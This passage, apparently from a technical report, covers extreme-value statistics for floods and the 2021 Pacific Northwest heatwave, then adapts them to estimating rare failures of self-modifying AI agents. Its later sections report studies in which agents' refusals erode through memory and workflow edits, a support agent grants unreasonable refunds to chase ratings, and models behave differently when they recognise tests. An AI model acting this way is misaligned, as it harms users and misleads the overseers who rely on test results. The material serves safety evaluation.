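*The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* (Sanchez et al., 2024) compared official floodplain maps with land use in 2,330 counties. In 2019, 24% of all developed land lay outside the mapped floodplain but within 250 metres of its edge.

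| Location | Share of land developed, 2019 | Growth in developed area, 2001–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the floodplain | 6% | 13% |
| 0–250 m outside | 15% | 18% |
| 250–500 m outside | 14% | 17–20% |
| More than 2 km outside | 4% | 17–20% |

Sanchez and colleagues interpret the concentration near the line as evidence of the safe development paradox. The growth figures support only part of this interpretation. Slower growth inside the floodplain is consistent with the maps discouraging construction there. But if the maps had also pushed new buildings to just outside the line, growth should have been faster there than farther away. It was about the same in both places. Much of the concentration could exist because towns have long grown up near rivers. A stronger test would compare places before and after officials moved the line.

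The study shows that the edge of the mapped floodplain is a poor guide to where floods stop. When Hurricane Florence flooded Beaufort County, North Carolina, in 2018, 23% of the flooded buildings were outside the floodplain but within 250 metres of it.

### How strong the evidence is

Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito reviewed 56 case studies of the levee effect and the safe development paradox in *When risk reduction backfires* (2026). They judged that 69.6% of the studies gave conclusive evidence of one or the other, and 5.4% reported that the effect was absent or that people had mitigated it. Researchers are more likely to study places where they suspect the effect, so the 69.6% figure can't be read as the share of all levees that have it.

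The reviewers also warn that 42.9% of the studies covered only exposure. More buildings behind a levee do not prove that the levee created a false sense of safety, because the new residents may be well prepared. The problem has become more common, affecting 68.8% of the papers from 2024 and 2025.

Some evidence points the other way. Di Baldassarre, Kreibich and colleagues (2018), in *An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended consequences*, cite studies from Germany and France in which households in protected areas took more precautions than those in unprotected areas or were more likely to have flood insurance. They also point out that levees are often built partly to allow growth behind them. A city may reasonably accept larger losses in a very rare flood in return for decades of economic activity, if it has counted those losses.

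### What to record

To separate these effects, Di Baldassarre and colleagues recommend collecting four series over several decades. Each has a counterpart for an AI agent.

| Flood data | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| River flows | Costs on a fixed set of tasks, which testers rerun for each version |
| Changes in flood protection | Changes in limits, permissions and monitoring, with their dates and the estimates that prompted them |
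| People and property in the flood area | The number and kind of real tasks, and the value of what the agent can affect |
| Preparedness | Human review, backups and the time people need to undo a failure |

Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks a month and fails on 2 in 100,000, and the average failure costs 50. The expected cost of failures is 100 a month. An update halves the failure rate, and the developer responds by letting the agent work on live systems instead of test copies. Use grows to 400,000 tasks a month and the average failure now costs 200, so the expected cost rises to 800 a month despite the lower failure rate.

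Rerunning the fixed tasks would show only the lower failure rate, and the monthly total would show only that cost had risen eightfold. With separate records, the developer could see that the update halved the cost, while growth in use and the higher stakes each quadrupled it. If the developer also recorded the decision to allow work on live systems, an analyst could use that decision as a covariate, as López and Francés did with reservoirs, instead of attributing the change to the passage of time.

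Such records would still show only an association, because developers tend to relax limits when an estimate looks good. To measure the effect of relaxing a limit, a developer could relax it for a randomly chosen half of its customers and compare the two groups before relaxing it for everyone. Software companies can often run this kind of experiment, which is rarely possible with dikes.

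## Fitting extremes that change with a covariate

Once analysts have a dated record of what changed, they can fit a distribution whose parameters depend on it, as hydrologists did with the reservoir index for Spanish rivers. Climate scientists have taken this approach furthest in extreme event attribution, which estimates how much human influence has changed the probability or severity of a type of extreme weather. They fit past extremes with a covariate such as global temperature, then compare the fitted tails for the present climate and a cooler one. The method has limits. In June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest was about 4 °C hotter than the maximum a standard fit allowed.

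### The attribution procedure

Analysts first define the event by choosing a variable, a region and a length of time. A heatwave could be the hottest day of the year at one weather station or the hottest ten-day average over a whole region.

They then choose a covariate to represent the suspected cause. *Statistics of Temperature Extremes and Implications for Electrical Power Infrastructure*, a 2026 analysis of heat in France, uses the annual mean temperature over Europe. *Attributing extreme-event probability to a source variable*, also from 2026, recommends including causes of the extremes and leaving out their effects. In one of its tests, a variable had no effect but was strongly correlated with the true cause. When the model also included the true cause, the share of the change wrongly attributed to that variable fell to about 2%. Omitting a real cause can therefore do more harm than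 including an irrelevant variable, though the paper warns against adding every measurable variable.

Next, the analysts let the parameters of the GEV distribution depend on the covariate, g. For temperature they often use the shift model, as Haufs, Bücher and Schröter (2026), in *Evidence Synthesis in Probabilistic Extreme Event Attribution*, describe:

$$\mu(g)=\mu_0+\alpha g,\qquad \psi(g)=\psi,\qquad \xi(g)=\xi$$

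The location μ rises by α for each unit of g, while the scale ψ and the shape ξ stay constant, so the whole distribution slides along the temperature axis. For rainfall, analysts often use a scale model instead:

$$\mu(g)=\mu_0e^{\alpha g},\qquad \psi(g)=\psi_0e^{\alpha g},\qquad \xi(g)=\xi$$

This raises every return level by the same percentage. The physical reason is that warmer air can hold roughly 7% more water vapour per degree. If extreme rainfall increased at that rate, 1.2 °C of warming would raise every return level by about 8%. The French analysis uses a third version, in which the location and the logarithm of the scale each depend linearly on the covariate.

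Analysts can likewise let the GPD's parameters depend on covariates when modelling exceedances above a threshold. *Analysing Extreme Rainfall via a Geometric Framework* (2026) cautions that useful covariates can be hard to identify because scientists do not fully understand the processes behind many extremes.

Analysts estimate the parameters by inserting each year's value of g into the GEV and finding the μ₀, α, ψ and ξ that make the observed maxima most probable. They can measure the uncertainty by refitting the model to many resamples of the data.

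They then compare the present climate, with covariate value g₁, with a counterfactual climate, with value g₀. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) describes the counterfactual as a world without human emissions and changes in land use. In the fitted GEV, it is simply a lower value of g. If x is the size of the event, the probability ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{p_1}{p_0}=\frac{1-G(x;\,g_1)}{1-G(x;\,g_0)}$$

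A ratio of 10 means that an event at least this large is ten times as likely in the present climate. The change in intensity is how much larger an event of the same rarity has become. In the shift model, it equals α(g₁ − g₀) for every return period.

Finally, analysts repeat the comparison with climate models that reproduce the relevant weather well enough, and combine the results. Some of these models can also simulate the counterfactual climate directly by leaving out human influence.

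### Why the shape usually stays constant

The probability ratio can depend heavily on the shape parameter. Suppose an event has a return period of 1,000 years today, the scale is 1.7 °C, and warming has raised the location by 2 °C.

| Shape | Return period without the warming | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 years | 3.2 |
| −0.1 | 14,500 years | 14.5 |
| −0.2 | about 1 billion years | about 1 million |
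| −0.3 | never | infinite |

The change in intensity is 2 °C in every row. The probability ratios differ because removing the warming also lowers the upper limit that a negative shape parameter implies, μ(g) − ψ/ξ, by 2 °C. This brings the limit closer to the event or below it. Attribution studies can therefore estimate the change in intensity much more precisely than the probability ratio.

Annual maxima give little information about the shape. *Model selection in extreme value regression* (Leach, Ewans and Jonathan, 2026) notes that a sample usually gives more information about the location than about the scale, and more about the scale than about the shape. For the Pacific Northwest, 72 annual maxima gave a 95% interval for the shape from −0.5 to 0, which includes the shape value in every row of the table. If the shape could also change with g, analysts would have to estimate two poorly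 known numbers from the same data.

There is some evidence that a constant shape is reasonable for temperature. Leach and colleagues cite a study that let all three parameters change over time. On average, the scale and shape changed little, and most of the increase in extreme temperatures came from changes in the location. But if warming did change the shape of the tail in a particular place, a model with a constant shape could not show it.

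### The heatwave of June 2021

In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heatwave on the Pacific Coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues followed the procedure of World Weather Attribution, a group that analyses extreme events soon after they happen. They averaged the daily maximum temperature over an area that includes Vancouver, Seattle and Portland, and took the highest value of each year. Their covariate was global mean temperature, smoothed over four years to reduce the influence of El Niño, a natural fluctuation in the Pacific Ocean. They used the shift model and set the counterfactual climate 1.2 °C cooler than 2021 to represent the late nineteenth century.

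The highest value before 2021 was 34.0 °C. In 2021 it was 39.7 °C. Philip and colleagues fitted the GEV in three ways.

| Treatment of 2021 | Estimated shape | Return period of 39.7 °C in the 2021 climate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | about −0.4 | infinite (upper limit 35.5 ± 1.3 °C) |
| Leave it out, but require an upper limit above 39.7 °C | about −0.2 | at least 10,000 years |
| Include it | about −0.2 | about 1,000 years (95% lower limit: 100) |

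The first fit described the data up to 2020 very well, with heat extremes warming about twice as fast as the globe. But its upper limit was 4.2 °C too low, more than three times the stated margin of error. That margin was two standard errors and covered uncertainty about the parameters, assuming the model was right.

The second fit used the fact that the event had happened but left its value out of the data. It matched the years up to 2020 noticeably worse. Philip and colleagues considered none of the three fully satisfactory but chose the third to estimate the return period.

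That fit gave a probability ratio of 390, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to infinity. The estimated change in intensity was 3.1 °C, with an interval from 1.2 to 4.8 °C. The data supported some increase in both probability and intensity, but the size of the probability ratio was almost unknown.

The researchers then checked each climate model's seasonal cycle, its spatial pattern of heat, and the scale and shape parameters of its fitted GEV. The accepted range for the shape parameter was so wide that every model passed. The scale check was stricter, and several models failed it because their hottest days varied too much or too little from year to year.

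Climate models can be too warm or too cool overall, so the researchers used the temperature that each model exceeded once in 1,000 years, which ranged from 30 to 43 °C, rather than 39.7 °C for every model. They then calculated how rare that temperature would have been in the cooler climate. For nine of the 21 sets of simulations that passed, the best estimate of the probability ratio was infinite. They replaced infinite values with 10,000 to combine the results.

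Together, the observations and models indicated that climate change had made the heatwave about 2 °C hotter and at least 150 times as likely. Philip and colleagues concluded that it would have been "virtually impossible without human-caused climate change". They also estimated that at 2 °C of global warming, such an event would occur every 5 to 10 years, based on their best estimate of a further 175-fold increase in probability. The lower limit, a threefold increase, would mean about once in 330 years.

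### Bad luck or a changed mechanism

All of these figures assume that the 2021 heatwave came from the same distribution as earlier ones and was very rare. Philip and colleagues describe another possibility, in which feedbacks amplified the heat in a way not seen in earlier heatwaves. The event would then belong to a different population, and the earlier data would be of little use for estimating how often it could recur. The difference matters for planning because the risk should keep rising roughly in line with global temperature if the event was bad luck, but could rise faster if the mechanism has changed.

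Bad luck is a more plausible explanation for the heatwave when we consider the whole world. The heat affected about 1.5% of the Earth's land, so Philip and colleagues estimated that there are about 60 separate areas where a similar heatwave could occur. If each area has one every 1,000 years, there should be one somewhere about every 15 years. This rough calculation assumes that the estimated return period applies to the whole affected area and that the areas are independent.

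Bad luck would be a less convincing explanation if the return period were much longer. *Explaining the unexplainable* (Zhang, Risser and colleagues, 2023) reports that temperatures this far above normal did occur in a large set of climate simulations, but only about once in 100,000 years at a given place. With 60 areas, an event that rare would happen somewhere only about once in 1,700 years.

The physical evidence is mixed. Philip and colleagues found that the air circulation was probably not exceptional compared with earlier summers, although the temperatures were. Dry soil may have added to the heat, because less water could evaporate and cool the surface. Zhang and colleagues describe a further contribution from an atmospheric river, a long band of moist air whose water vapour condensed and warmed the air several days before the heatwave. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) reports that past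 heatwaves had similar causes, but that several of these were unusually strong in 2021. The 2021 heatwave could therefore still have been an unlucky combination of familiar causes.

In *Anthropogenic Contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave*, Bercos-Hickey, O'Brien and Wehner (2022) fitted a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution to each weather station's record separately. Without 2021, a goodness-of-fit test generally gave p-values above 0.2, consistent with a GEV, but the p-values fell below 0.05 when 2021 was included. They concluded that the 2021 temperatures came from a different distribution and that this technique could not support any statement about greenhouse gases.

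The test is inconclusive, because a very unlikely draw from the old distribution would also produce a poor fit. Poor fits at many stations are not independent evidence, since all the stations recorded the same heatwave.

Bercos-Hickey and colleagues then used a method that does not need the event's probability. They ran regional weather models with the conditions of June 2021, and again with the effect of global warming removed, and found that warming had made the heatwave about 0.8–1 °C hotter. Philip and colleagues' estimate was higher, at 2 °C, but the two figures measure different things. The regional simulations held the large-scale weather pattern fixed, so they left out any effect of warming on the pattern itself. Philip and colleagues compared the temperatures of 1-in-1,000-year heatwaves in two climates, whatever weather produced them.

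### Studying a place because it was hit

Researchers analysed the Pacific Northwest in 2021 because it had just had an extraordinary heatwave. Statisticians call an event that prompts its own analysis a trigger event, and including it creates selection bias. If 60 independent regions each have a 1% chance of a 100-year heatwave in a given year, there is a 45% chance that at least one region will be hit. A team that always studies the latest region to be hit will see far more extreme events than a team that picks regions at random.

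Including the trigger event in the data makes it look more common than it is. Simple counting makes the highest value in a 72-year record look like roughly a 72-year event, even if its true return period is 10,000 years. A fitted curve also uses the other values, but the highest one still pulls the curve upwards.

Leaving the event out causes the opposite problem. Because the analysis began when something extreme happened, the remaining years contain nothing as extreme, and the fitted tail will tend to be too light. World Weather Attribution normally leaves the event out, but Philip and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate the return period.

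They included the 2021 value partly because they thought the selection bias was limited. They chose the general region because of the heat, but set the boundaries of the study area by population and terrain. The bias would have been worse if they had drawn the boundaries around the most extreme temperatures. Choosing the places and defining what counts as an event before one happens would avoid much of this bias.

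### More covariates and pooled stations

Zhang and colleagues asked whether a better model of the earlier data could have anticipated the 2021 heatwave, instead of changing how they treated 2021 itself. They compared four models using records from 438 US stations for 1950 to 2020. The first was a separate shift model for each station, with greenhouse gases as the only covariate. The second added covariates for drought, El Niño and urban growth. The third also made the parameters vary smoothly with location and terrain, so that each station's estimate drew on its neighbours' data. The fourth also accounted for one heatwave affecting many stations at once.

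Risser (2024), in *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves*, applied a similar series of models to 7,992 stations around the world and tested the models on 1,541 temperatures that were at least four standard deviations above the usual annual maximum for their station. Risser selected these temperatures by a fixed rule and kept them all out of the fits, which reduced the bias from trigger events. The table shows how often each study's models allowed for the temperatures that occurred. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%.

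| Model | Zhang and colleagues: stations where 2021 exceeded the estimated upper limit | Risser: test temperatures very likely within the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each station alone, one covariate | 38% | 16.2% |
| Each station alone, several covariates | 28% | 11.8% |
| Several covariates, parameters pooled across stations | 10.3% | 93.9% |
| The same, allowing for shared heatwaves | 3.4% | 85.7% |

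The share of test temperatures that were very likely possible was 69.5 percentage points higher under the most complex model than under the simplest. This difference is the basis for Risser's statement that about 70% of the most extreme heatwaves seem impossible only because of the analysis method.

Most of the improvement came from pooling. In the worldwide study, extra covariates without pooling made the results worse. Stations had about 77 annual maxima on average, from which the model with several covariates estimated nine parameters per station. This made 71,928 parameters across all stations, compared with 6,052 for the pooled models. Covariates can still matter when the data support them. When Zhang and colleagues removed urban growth from their most complex model, the share of stations above the limit rose from 3.4% to 9.4%.

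Checking only that temperatures stay below a model's upper limit is a weak test, because a model with no limit would always pass. Risser's test set also contained only extreme temperatures, so the test did not penalize a tail that was too heavy. But pooling also lowered some limits that were physically implausible. Some single-station fits allowed temperatures more than 20 standard deviations above a typical annual maximum, while the most complex pooled model usually put the limit at 4 to 5 standard deviations, and at up to 7 or 8 in some inland areas.

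Pooling data over a larger region reduces random error but may increase bias by including places with different climates. *Regional Pooling in Extreme Event Attribution Studies* (2023) describes this trade-off and proposes statistical tests for choosing which places to combine.

Better tail estimates also made attribution possible for more events. For 406 of Risser's 1,541 test temperatures, the simplest model's best estimate of the probability was zero in both the present and pre-industrial climates, so the probability ratio was undefined. With the most complex model, this happened for 51. Only 21 of the temperatures were possible in the present climate but impossible in the pre-industrial one.

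For many of the others, the estimated ratio was below 1, which would mean that greenhouse gases had made the event less likely. A large share of these came from eastern North America, where stations are dense and some areas have cooled. Philip and colleagues attribute the decline in heat extremes there to irrigation and changes in land use and farming. When a covariate rises steadily, as greenhouse gases do, its estimated effect can include the effects of anything else that changed over the same decades. Risser warns that this kind of attribution can reveal complex changes but does not explain them.

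### When a stationary model is better

Hydrologists have argued for years about whether covariates improve flood estimates. After some researchers declared stationarity "dead" in 2008, Serinaldi and Kilsby replied with *Stationarity is undead* (2015), which re-examined three published examples from American rivers and included the uncertainty from the choice of model. A covariate adds parameters, and analysts must also choose how the extremes depend on it. If they choose a form only because it fits the data, the extra uncertainty can cancel any improvement, and a wrong choice can give physically impossible results. In such cases, Serinaldi and Kilsby recommend keeping a stationary model and stating its uncertainty properly.

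Whether a trend is worth including depends partly on how much uncertainty it adds. In a simplified example, 70 annual maxima vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 2 °C. A stationary model estimates the mean with a standard error of 0.24 °C. Adding a linear trend doubles the standard error for the final year to 0.48 °C. For 70 years after the record ends, the standard error is about 1.3 °C.

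But if the mean was rising, the stationary estimate for the final year is too low by half the total rise. Counting both kinds of error, fitting a trend gives the better estimate only if the mean rose by more than about 0.8 °C over the record. The same threshold applies to any future year if the trend continues at the same rate.

That proviso is important to Serinaldi and Kilsby because a model with a trend has to remain valid for as long as a structure is in use, and a good fit to past data does not guarantee this. They therefore want evidence of a well-defined mechanism and more information than the record from a single site.

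Slater, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Nonstationary weather and water extremes*, conclude that changing distributions are useful mainly when there are good reasons to expect plausible and predictable drivers. They also note that an apparent trend can be misleading, since a 30-year shift may be a temporary departure in a 100-year record. Reservoirs are a known physical driver of floods, and greenhouse gases are one of heat, since physics predicts the warming independently of any station's data.

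The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans make it seem. Both would reject a trend that an analyst found by trying many curves on one short record. A sound physical driver is also not enough to make an estimate reliable. For the 2021 heatwave, global temperature was a reasonable covariate and the shift model fitted the earlier years well, but the estimated upper limit was still far too low.

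### Choosing a model and combining the evidence

Analysts who are considering several models often compare them with a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. One is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

$$\mathrm{BIC}=-2\log L+k\log n$$

Here L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. The model with the lowest score is preferred. With 72 annual maxima, each extra parameter adds 4.3 to the score. The older Akaike criterion adds only 2, so it tends to select more complex models.

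Leach and colleagues tested such criteria on temperatures simulated from 11 known models, whose GEV parameters were constant or changed over time in various ways. Each dataset had 86 years of values for each of three emissions scenarios. They then measured how well the model each criterion selected predicted the change in the 100-year return level over a century.

BIC did best, followed by the Akaike criterion. Two newer criteria, DIC and WAIC, did much worse. When the true parameters were constant, BIC always selected the constant model, so it avoided the false trends that worry Serinaldi and Kilsby. However, the candidates always included the true model, which is rare with real data. Leach and colleagues recommend running a similar simulation for each new kind of problem.

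Risser's results also suggest caution about WAIC, which is based mostly on ordinary years and may be a poor guide to the far tail. It favoured the simplest single-station model, but the pooled models assigned much higher probabilities to the extreme temperatures Risser had kept out of the fits.

World Weather Attribution estimates the probability ratio separately from each dataset and climate model, then averages the results. Haufs and colleagues recently found that the combined intervals are usually too wide. In one example, adding more models that all agreed did not narrow the interval. Overly wide intervals reduce the chance of a false claim, but they can also hide a real change.

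Haufs and colleagues propose combining the GEV parameters before calculating the probability ratio. This makes infinite ratios less common and lets analysts use the same combined model for events of different sizes. In simulations, this method and a corrected version of the original both did substantially better than the original. The estimated influence of global warming on the heavy rain of Storm Boris in central Europe in September 2024 was statistically significant under both, but not under the original. The new method still assumes that the chosen GEV model is adequate. If the fits to all the datasets share an error, such as a shape parameter wrongly held constant, combining them will not reveal it.

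Other researchers are replacing the single yearly maximum with a fuller description of the event. *A spatio-temporal statistical framework for heatwave attribution under climate change* (Gasser, Segers and Ragone, 2026) defines a regional heatwave by both duration and area. Places covering at least 60% of the region must each have at least three consecutive days above a high threshold. The paper's model simulates daily temperatures across the region, so it can estimate how climate change affects the persistence of heatwaves as well as their peak. The model still uses a GEV with a constant shape for the most extreme temperatures. The paper applies it to simulations from one climate model.

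Machine learning can include many more covariates than a GEV fit, but it has similar problems with extrapolation. Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025), in *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, tested it on California wildfires from 2003 to 2020. Estimates for individual fires depended heavily on the algorithm's design, and models that scored well on standard prediction metrics did not reliably have small attribution errors. Predictions also became substantially worse when the climate scenario changed, which is a problem because attribution depends on comparing scenarios. Chou and colleagues recommend reporting results for groups of fires instead of single ones, and measuring how far the conditions in each scenario differ from the training data.

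## Choosing covariates for an agent that changes itself

Climate scientists can use global temperature as a covariate because physics links it to heat extremes. An agent that rewrites its memory, tools or weights has several possible covariates, and the agent's own actions change some of them. Experiments since 2025 show that such changes can raise failure rates, gradually or suddenly, but not yet which covariate best predicts the far tail.

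### Failure rates before and after self-modification

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. To study changes to the model, they used Absolute-Zero, in which a language model writes its own coding problems and trains on solving them. They ran it for 200 steps and tested the model on harmful requests every 10 steps. The share it handled safely declined gradually, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

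In the memory experiment, a coding agent saved strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and was then asked to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references reduced that share to 13.1%.

Another memory experiment followed a customer service agent through 100 rounds of simulated conversations. Its behaviour on test queries was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. A smooth trend fitted to the first 50 rounds would not have predicted the change. The experiment covered a single scenario with ten test queries at each check, so the timing is only an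 illustration.

An automatic optimizer improved an agent's workflow for coding tasks over 20 rounds. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and harmful outputs rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The optimized workflow made three attempts and combined them. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was sometimes the most harmful.

The tool experiments measured the level of risk but not how it changed. In 25 cases, agents could create a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it where security mattered. On average across eight models, they behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the later tasks. When agents considered importing outside software containing hidden malicious code, the best model refused only 7.3% of the time.

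In a before-and-after comparison, chance variation can look like an effect of self-modification, because the same agent may behave differently each time it runs. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) therefore paired each evolving agent with one that could not change itself. Both worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The evolving agent could edit its instructions, memory procedures or tools, but not its weights. After five tasks that encouraged such edits, the researchers froze it and gave both agents five safety tests. They ran 48 such sequences with each of three models.

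The evolved agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), and the unchanged agents paired with them failed none. The zero is largely a result of the design, because Das and colleagues first kept only tests that the unchanged agent passed, then rewrote them to find cases where only the evolved agent failed. Across all the candidate tests, the evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32.2%) and the unchanged agents failed 833 (24.3%). These rates are a better guide to the size of the effect, although the search was still biased towards failures by evolved agents, and many candidates were revisions of the same test and so not independent.

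A language model also judged whether each failure could be traced to an earlier edit. The paired design supports attributing failures to self-modification as a whole, but attributing them to a single edit would require comparing the agent with one that differs only in that edit, which Das and colleagues leave to future work.

Both studies measure failure rates in deliberately risky tests, and those rates are far higher than 1 in 100,000. Neither study fits a distribution to the severity of the failures, so their results can't be used to estimate the shape parameter.

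### Candidate covariates

A useful covariate should be measurable before a failure occurs and have a plausible causal link to large losses. It should also stay within the tested range, or close to it.

| Covariate | How to measure it | Why it might cause extremes | Future values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training step | Count updates to the weights | Training can erode refusals and other safeguards | Always beyond the tested range |
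| Distance from the tested version | Compare action probabilities on a fixed set of tasks | New behaviour may include untested failures | Likely to grow until the next test |
| Memory size | Count stored entries and those retrieved for each task | Records of past successes can encourage the agent to act when it should refuse | Storage may keep growing, but a cap can limit retrieval |
| Tool set | List each version's tools and permissions | A tool can make an error irreversible | A new tool has no past data |
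| Task difficulty | Estimate how long a skilled person would need | Errors can build up over a long task | Users may bring harder tasks as the agent improves |
| Autonomy | Count actions between human approvals | An error can spread before anyone intervenes | Likely to rise as trust in the agent grows |

The training step is easy to record but may be a poor predictor of failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested 50 versions of a simulated humanoid from successive points in its training, for 160,000 episodes each. The failure rate did not fall steadily, and the final version was not reliable. A count of generations can be even less informative. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines a rule that keeps the current program when it and all its proposed replacements fail validation, so the generation number could rise while the same faulty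 program stayed in use.

Distance from the tested version is a more relevant covariate, but the average distance can be small even when a change is dangerous. Suppose an update changes an agent's actions on only one task in 10,000, and the new actions cause a disaster. The average change in its action probabilities would be at most 0.0001. Distance is therefore more useful as a warning than as a predictor, and a small value is not evidence of safety.

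The evidence is strongest for memory. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave agents memories of harmless tasks and then tested them on harmful ones. The share of harmful tasks the agents carried out rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. For GPT-4o on one set of web tasks, it rose from 37% to 50%.

Another experiment showed that the content of the memories mattered, not just the length of the prompt. With memories that GPT-4o accumulated during use, the figure on the same web tasks was 51%. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, it was 38%, near the original 37%. Retrieving more entries for each task also made the agent less safe, so the number retrieved is probably a better covariate than the total stored.

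A single count of memories is incomplete because memories of refusing harmful tasks made agents safer, but also made them refuse harmless ones. A model should include separate counts for memories of completed actions and memories of refusals. It should also allow for a nonlinear trend, because failure rates rose quickly at first and then levelled off, although they kept rising in some runs of more than 800 steps.

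Counting an agent's tools would treat a calculator and a payment system as equal, so each powerful tool needs its own yes-or-no covariate. In SEABench, agents that edited their tools failed 55.8% of the final safety tests, compared with 38.8% for those that edited their instructions and 37.1% for those that edited their memory procedures. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request instead of by default. The failure rates come from the selected tests, so the ranking might differ in ordinary use.

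Testers should measure task difficulty independently of the agent, for example by the failure rate of a fixed reference model. The agent's own failure rate falls when the agent improves, even if the tasks stay the same. The number of actions between approvals measures only part of autonomy, since ten actions in a test copy of a payment system are less dangerous than one in the live system. The permissions in the tool list therefore need to show whether the agent can act on the live system.

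A developer with few exceedances cannot estimate the effects of all six covariates. Retrieved memories, task difficulty, autonomy and a few powerful tools would be a reasonable first set, because each could plausibly affect the risk directly and testers can vary each one. The developer could add the training step if it improved predictions for later versions.

### Rerunning a frozen version

Testers can directly compare a frozen version of the agent with its successor by giving both the same tasks, files and tool responses, whereas climate scientists have to infer the counterfactual from a fitted curve or a weather model.

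Pairing also shows differences between the agents that an average would hide. Both agents failed 591 of the SEABench candidate tests, only the evolved agent failed another 514, and only the unchanged agent failed another 242. Self-modification may have prevented some failures while causing about twice as many others, although some of these differences would be due to chance. Repeating each pair several times would show how many were due to chance.

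Testers can also change one component at a time, as Zhao and colleagues did when they replaced memories with instructions. They can copy an agent, let each copy evolve separately and see how much the results vary. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that average performance could improve while individual copies' abilities deteriorated severely. Testers can't see this variation in a single history. For example, the customer service agent's behaviour might not have changed at round 60 if it had never received a high rating for that refund.

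The accuracy of a rerun depends on how well it reproduces the agent's environment, which for an agent that edits files and sends network requests includes things outside the conversation. Letting an untested version act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate tool responses in coding tasks at OpenAI. They gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a separate model was shown a real and a simulated session, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is close to guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of this help.

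Rare harms seldom appear even when testers rerun an agent many times, and testers cannot run a version that does not exist yet. A covariate model could help with both problems by combining data from many versions and predicting the risk of the next one, but it would need stronger assumptions than the covariate model used for climate data.

### Where the climate method fails

An agent's covariates can respond to its tail estimate almost immediately, because a developer who sees a low estimate may grant more autonomy, whereas global temperature does not respond to an attribution study within the period the study covers. The performative feedback described earlier can therefore distort the fitted effect. Suppose greater autonomy doubles any version's failure rate, but the developer grants it only to versions that would otherwise fail a quarter as often as the rest. The autonomous versions will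 fail half as often as the others, and autonomy will appear to make agents safer in a simple fit.

Testers can separate the effect of an agent's version from the effect of its autonomy by running every version at every level of autonomy, including levels the developer would not allow in real use. They can do the same with memory and tools. These effects are harder to separate in data from ordinary deployment.

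A new tool creates a different problem. If no earlier version of the agent could send payments, the earlier cost data contain no information about mistaken payments, however well the model fits. The 2021 heatwave raised a similar question because it may have involved a new mechanism.

The agent may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. In alignment tests of GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues found reasoning about the oversight process in 62–76% of samples, compared with 0.12% in real use. They judged that such reasoning affected the model's decisions more often in those tests than in replayed conversations. If later versions recognize tests more often, the harm measured in tests could fall with the training step while harm in real use stays the same. A covariate model would then wrongly predict less harm in real use. Replaying real conversations reduces this problem, and checking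 how often each version identifies a test would show whether the problem was getting worse.

### Learning from weaker versions

Old versions of an agent can help testers even when their failure rates differ from the new version's. Uesato and colleagues studied a humanoid that had to stay standing from a random starting pose. A typical well-trained version fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing found too few falls to show which poses were dangerous. Earlier versions fell more often, and the researchers had already recorded those falls during training.

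They trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure, f(x), from the starting condition x and information about the version, such as its training step. They then tested the final agent mainly on conditions with high predicted risk. Their procedure draws a random condition, accepts it with probability f(x)^α, and repeats until it has n accepted conditions. The estimate of the failure rate is

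$$\hat p=\frac{Z}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{C_t}{f(x_t)^{\alpha}}$$

where C is 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise, and Z is the average of f(x)^α over ordinary conditions. Dividing by f(x)^α corrects for the extra tests of risky conditions. If f is exactly right, α = 1/2 gives the least variable estimate.

| Episodes needed | Random testing | Testing guided by earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid: find one failure (median of five agents) | 110,000 | 33 |
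| Humanoid: estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, with 95% reliability | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Driving: find one failure (median of five agents) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving: estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, with 95% reliability | 11,000 | 750 |

This form of pooling is relatively safe because the earlier versions only determine which cases are tested, and every failure in the estimate comes from the current version. If the predictor is wrong but never gives a zero probability, the estimate is still correct on average. The predicted overall failure rate does not affect the estimate, because multiplying f by a constant multiplies Z and the denominator by the same constant.

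The predictor must still identify the right conditions. Uesato and colleagues assume that earlier versions fail "in related ways" to the final one. If the new version fails in an unfamiliar way, the predictor may assign a low probability of failure to the conditions that cause it, and testers will rarely try them. With a limited number of tests, the estimate will then usually be too low. Rerunning only the conditions that caused old failures is even less reliable. One of the five humanoid agents passed every such test but fell from other starting poses.

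Other researchers have since used this idea or related ones. *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (2022) uses the same kind of predictor to find failures in learned controllers. *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (2020) reuses what a search algorithm has learned about one system when testing the next. This was more efficient than starting from scratch on four problems involving gridworlds and driving.

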